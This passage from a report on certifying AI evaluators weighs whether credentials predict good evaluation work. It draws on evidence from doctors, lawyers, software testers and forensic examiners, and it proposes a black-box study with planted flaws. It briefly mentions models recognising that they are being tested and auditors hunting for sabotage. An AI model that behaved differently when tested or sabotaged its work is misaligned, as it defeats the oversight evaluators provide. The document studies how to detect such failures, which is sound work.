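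| Task | Evaluators who did it in 2026 | In 2027 | Hours to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines what a test measures | 95% | 95% | None |
| Searches visible reasoning for signs that the model recognised the test | 70% | 30% | None |
| Runs tests under several user identities | 5% | 45% | 4 |
| Supervises an agent during its run | 20% | 60% | 60 |

The formula gives a skill change of 1.2, with equal contributions from the three tasks whose shares moved. But averaged over all evaluators, learning to vary the user's identity took 1.6 hours (40 per cent of 4), while learning to supervise agents took 24. The certifying body could cover user identities in a short notice to certificate holders, but it would need a course and an assessment for supervising agents.

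Self-reports can also be wrong, because people may forget how long they took to learn something or claim to do what they think they should. The body could check a sample of them against the methods sections of published evaluations. Self-reports and methods sections would become more important if certification succeeded. Deming and Noray warn that job advertisements may understate change in licensed jobs, because employers don't list what they assume every recent entrant has learned. Once employers could ask for a certified AI evaluator, their advertisements might stay the same from year to year even if the work had changed a lot.

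## Whether credentials predict good work

Even an exam that matches evaluators' current work may fail to identify the people who do that work well. Experts judge content validity by whether the questions cover the job, but this doesn't show that people who pass find more faults at work than people who fail. An evaluator may know that she should read the transcripts and still skim them because the client wants the report by Friday. A certifying body that claims the people it certifies do better work therefore needs evidence of how they perform after the exam.

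### Why the evidence is hard to collect

Kane's point about bar exams applies to any licence. People who fail never practise, so nobody can compare their work with that of people who pass. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl note in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2025) that voluntary certification makes the comparison possible, because uncertified people can also do the work.

Comparing reports by certified and uncertified evaluators can still mislead, because better employers may hire more certified staff. If certified evaluators worked mostly at firms that negotiate full access to models and have a second person check every report, their reports would be better even if the exam measured nothing useful.

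Serious failures are also rare. Suppose that one AI evaluation in 200 misses a fault that later causes serious harm, and that certification halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 9,400 evaluations by certified people and 9,400 by uncertified people. If six developers each had one audit a year, collecting that many would take more than 3,000 years.

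Researchers can instead use a more frequent outcome, such as supervisors' ratings. Kane objects that someone must then show the ratings are valid, a point Margolis and her co-authors repeat.

### Exam scores and patients' survival

Medicine has some of the best evidence because hospitals treat large numbers of similar patients and record who dies. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital, which removes much of the distortion that would arise if high scorers worked at better hospitals. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter of the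 certification exam were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0). Since 3.5 per cent of all patients died within seven days, this amounts to roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations.

The ratings that doctors received at the end of their training predicted none of the outcomes. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that a 2021 study of emergency medicine trainees found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 between scores on one part of the US medical licensing exam and ratings of the same type. The ratings may have been the weaker measure, so these low correlations don't show that the exam is nearly worthless.

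Patient outcomes also provide some evidence that the licensing exam predicts good work. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with 6 per cent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (confidence interval 1 to 11). The true relationship may be stronger, because the people with the lowest scores never became doctors.

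After accounting for exam scores and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that patients of doctors with a specialist certificate had about 13 per cent lower odds of death, but the difference was not statistically significant. An exam score can therefore be informative without showing that the pass mark, or the title that comes with it, separates safe doctors from unsafe ones. Hospitals accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of death, compared with 5 per cent for doctors. If AI evaluation is similar, a buyer might learn more from a firm's record than from its staff's certificates.

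Studies that compare certified and uncertified doctors have mixed results. Margolis and colleagues cite one in which heart attack patients treated by certified doctors had 19 per cent lower mortality. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes another, of 101,251 heart attack patients, in which certified doctors more often gave the recommended drugs but their patients were no more likely to survive. Certified internists are also five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, but the two groups may differ in many ways besides the exam. Two of the three people who wrote the *Assessment* chapter work for organisations that run medical exams, and one of them, Rebecca Lipner, also co-wrote the study of hospital doctors. The Pennsylvania study came from the body that holds the licensing exam's data. These links don't invalidate the results, but independent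 researchers should repeat the work.

### Evidence on renewal

The case for compulsory renewal is weaker. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies of doctors who keep their certification up to date. These doctors had better outcomes in 16 studies and worse outcomes in 3, while the other 14 showed no association. The studies are too poor for firm conclusions, according to the review, which is a commentary. Counting studies also gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

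Policy changes allow better comparisons because doctors of similar age can fall on either side of a new rule. Margolis and colleagues report two such comparisons. In one, doctors who had to maintain their certification cost Medicare $167 less per patient each year with no loss of quality. In the other, women who had never had breast screening were 8.5 per cent more likely to get it if their doctor was subject to the rule. But according to the commentary, avoidable hospital admissions did not fall, and care in veterans' hospitals did not differ between doctors whose certificates expired and those whose did not.

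This evidence is relevant to proposals to make evaluators renew their endorsements often. Renewal might plausibly help evaluators more than doctors because evaluators' techniques change faster, but studies of doctors can't confirm this.

### Lawyers and software testers

Researchers in Nevada asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate lawyers with one to five years' experience. According to Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), 37 per cent of the 1,414 eligible lawyers took part. Scores on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. Judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written parts, perhaps because judges see more of lawyers' written arguments.

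The article, by a law school dean and the chairman of the state's bar examiners, concludes that the profession has mistakenly relied on the exam to determine minimum competence. Its data can't show that, because everyone in the study had passed. A height requirement for basketball players could look useless in the same way if researchers studied only professionals, who are nearly all tall.

Software testing is closer to AI evaluation, but the evidence in *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026) consists of opinions. Four experts rated the accuracy of benefits that practitioners claimed for a widely held testing certificate, using a five-point scale. Claims that it helped people's careers averaged 4.5, while claims that it made testing more structured and efficient averaged 3.0. Employers may therefore reward a certificate whether or not it improves the work.

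### Written tests, practical tests and range restriction

The Nevada study illustrates range restriction, which occurs when researchers can observe only people with a narrow range of scores. It weakens correlations, and a standard formula corrects for it. If *r* is the correlation in the observed group, and *U* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the observed group, the corrected correlation is

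*rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Suppose an exam fails the lowest 30 per cent of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, passing scores are about 70 per cent as spread out as all scores, so *U*, the spread of all scores divided by the spread of passing scores, is 1.43. A correlation of 0.30 between scores and performance among people who passed then implies a correlation of 0.41 among all candidates.

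The formula is sound, but psychologists who study hiring applied it too widely. They took *U* mainly from studies that tested applicants and later measured how those hired performed, where the restriction can be severe. But about 80 per cent of studies test people who already have the job. Their employers hired them by other means, so their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' do. If the spread of their scores is 95 per cent of the applicants', an observed correlation of 0.30 should rise only to 0.31. The larger correction gives 0.41, which is about a third too high.

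Paul Sackett and three co-authors pointed this out in a 2022 review of earlier meta-analyses, and made corrections only where they had a sound basis. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the 2022 estimates with the standard ones from 1998. Each figure is an average correlation with overall job performance. The last column gives the value that the correlation would exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

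| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The ranking changed because the old corrections had inflated the estimates for some methods more than others, and because newer data were available for some methods. Work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job, dropped from first place to below job knowledge tests. The gap between job knowledge tests (0.40) and work samples (0.33) is too small to show that written tests are generally better, since both figures vary considerably across settings. But a certifying body can't assume that a practical exam predicts performance better just because it looks more like the job.

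Other psychologists objected that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues reply that it matters only in unusual conditions, for example when an employer has hired no more than a tenth of applicants using a test very similar to the one under study. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they add that omitting the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate, and that they support making the correction when researchers have the necessary information.

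These correlations are useful, but predictions based on them will often be wrong. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, someone who scores above average has a 63 per cent chance of being an above-average performer when the correlation is 0.40, and a 61 per cent chance when it is 0.33. For someone with above-average years of experience, the chance is 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. This counts against rules like the EU code's, which accepts three years of applied work as a sign of expertise.

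The results are also a problem for anyone who wants to certify lasting skills. Methods tied to a particular job predicted performance better than measures of general ability or personality, but job-specific knowledge goes out of date fastest in AI evaluation. Experimental design and statistics fall somewhere between a general trait and job knowledge, so the table doesn't show how well a core exam would predict evaluators' work. The results also don't weaken the main argument for practical exams, which is that they stay current for longer, because these studies didn't test that.

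### What exists for AI evaluators

No published study appears to have compared the work of certified and uncertified AI evaluators. The nearest evidence is the small trial by Shenoy and colleagues, in which more experienced auditors did not clearly find more sabotage. Kalkar and colleagues want an organisation's official designation to depend on its staff holding current certification, though they acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet.

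A respected credential in another field doesn't guarantee consistent judgements about AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had given to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and scoring guide, but their agreement ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the customary minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

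Jafari and colleagues concluded from interviews that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible philosophies. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the user engaged. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats the same figures as a sign that nobody had defined clearly enough what the psychiatrists were rating. If that is right, a better definition would bring their ratings together, but it wouldn't resolve differences of philosophy. With only three raters, it is hard to tell which explanation is correct. Either way, the study measured agreement, so it can't show which psychiatrist was right. A test of evaluators' credentials needs cases with known answers.

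### A study that could test a credential

Forensic scientists already run such tests, called black-box studies, which score only the examiners' conclusions. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. About four-fifths of the examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, and a few made most of the errors. A small sample can easily include no weak performers. If one person in five makes serious errors, a random group of ten will include none of them about 11 per cent of the time.

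For AI evaluators, the organisers could build 48 systems, each in two versions, one with a planted flaw and one without. Each participant would examine only one version of 16 different systems, 8 with a flaw and 8 without. Everyone would have the same time, access and AI assistance, and the markers would not know who was certified.

Participants, including experienced people who had never applied for the certificate, would first take the certification exam. The organisers would pay a bonus for good scores so that people with nothing to gain from the certificate would still try. People who failed could stay in the study, because they would not need the certificate to work as evaluators. The organisers would also record how many evaluations each participant had done.

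The study would compare three results.

- **Detection** is the share of planted flaws that a participant finds.
- **False alarms** are the sound systems that a participant condemns. If people who passed found 55 per cent of flaws and condemned 40 per cent of sound systems, while the others found 40 and condemned 25, the exam would mainly have picked out more suspicious people.
- **Calibration** is whether participants' confidence matches how often they are right. Each states the probability that a system is flawed, and the organisers average the squared errors. Saying 90 per cent about a sound system costs 0.81, and saying 60 per cent costs 0.36.

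The organisers should decide in advance how to treat uncertain and missing answers. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested 86 examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. The examiners wrongly attributed two people's handwriting to one person in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 per cent. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that the total included 547 inconclusive answers. Without them, the error rate is 3.6 per cent. Missing answers, the subject of *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, could distort the comparison more if weaker evaluators skipped the hardest cases. To prevent this, the organisers could pay only for complete sets.

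### How many evaluators and cases it would need

Suppose the organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between the detection rates of people who passed and people who failed, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each person examines *k* flawed systems, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *d*²

people, where *V* is the variance of one person's detection rate:

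*V* = 0.25 × (1 + 0.2 × (*k* − 1)) ÷ *k*

The 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a result that is either a hit or a miss, and 0.2 is the reliability of a single case in the earlier practical exam example. The table gives the number of people in each group.

| Flawed systems per person | To detect 10 points | To detect 15 points | To detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 175 | 98 |
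| 4 | 157 | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 118 | 53 | 30 |
| 16 | 98 | 44 | 25 |

A difference of 15 percentage points, such as 55 per cent compared with 40, would probably matter to a buyer. If each person evaluated 8 flawed systems, the study would need 53 people per group to detect it. With 16 systems each, it would still need 44 per group.

This calculation assumes that people who pass have the same advantage on every flaw. If the advantage varies from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 20 points, and everyone examines the same 8 flaws, the chance of detecting an average difference of 15 points falls from 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. Spreading the work over 48 flaws and recruiting 74 people per group brings the chance back to 80 per cent.

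The full study would therefore need 148 evaluators, each working 24 hours if a case takes 90 minutes. Building the 48 systems at 50 hours each would bring the total to about 6,000 hours, not much more than CompTIA spends on one new exam. Finding the evaluators would be harder, because if the field had 600 working evaluators, the study would need a quarter of them, and enough would have to fail the exam to fill the second group. A pilot with 20 or 30 people could first test whether the assumptions about reliability and variation are realistic.

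Even the full study could not show whether a written or a practical exam predicts good work slightly better, because distinguishing correlations as close as 0.40 and 0.33 would take well over a thousand evaluators.

### What the study could not settle

If people who passed the exam did better work, a buyer would have a reason to prefer them. A government considering compulsory certification would also need to know whether preparing for the exam improves anyone's work, because able people may simply be more likely to pass. To find out, the organisers could offer a free course to a random half of a group of volunteers, then give both halves the same cases.

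Participants would also work alone and without a client, so the study would not show whether a certified evaluator would report an unwelcome finding to a developer that might hire her again, or notice when a colleague's conclusion went beyond the evidence.

The most serious gap is that the organisers can't plant threats that nobody knows about yet. They could narrow it by holding back some cases until researchers discover a new type of flaw after the exam. If people who passed in January were also better at finding a flaw first described in June, the exam would probably be measuring something that transfers to new problems. Evaluators could also archive their reports and test records, so that when a new flaw came to light, researchers could check who had examined an affected system and noted something odd. But this would produce few cases, and slowly. The Pennsylvania researchers could study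 five common illnesses, including pneumonia and stroke, that doctors had treated for generations, whereas an evaluator who is good at recognising a new type of failure may get only one or two chances to show it.
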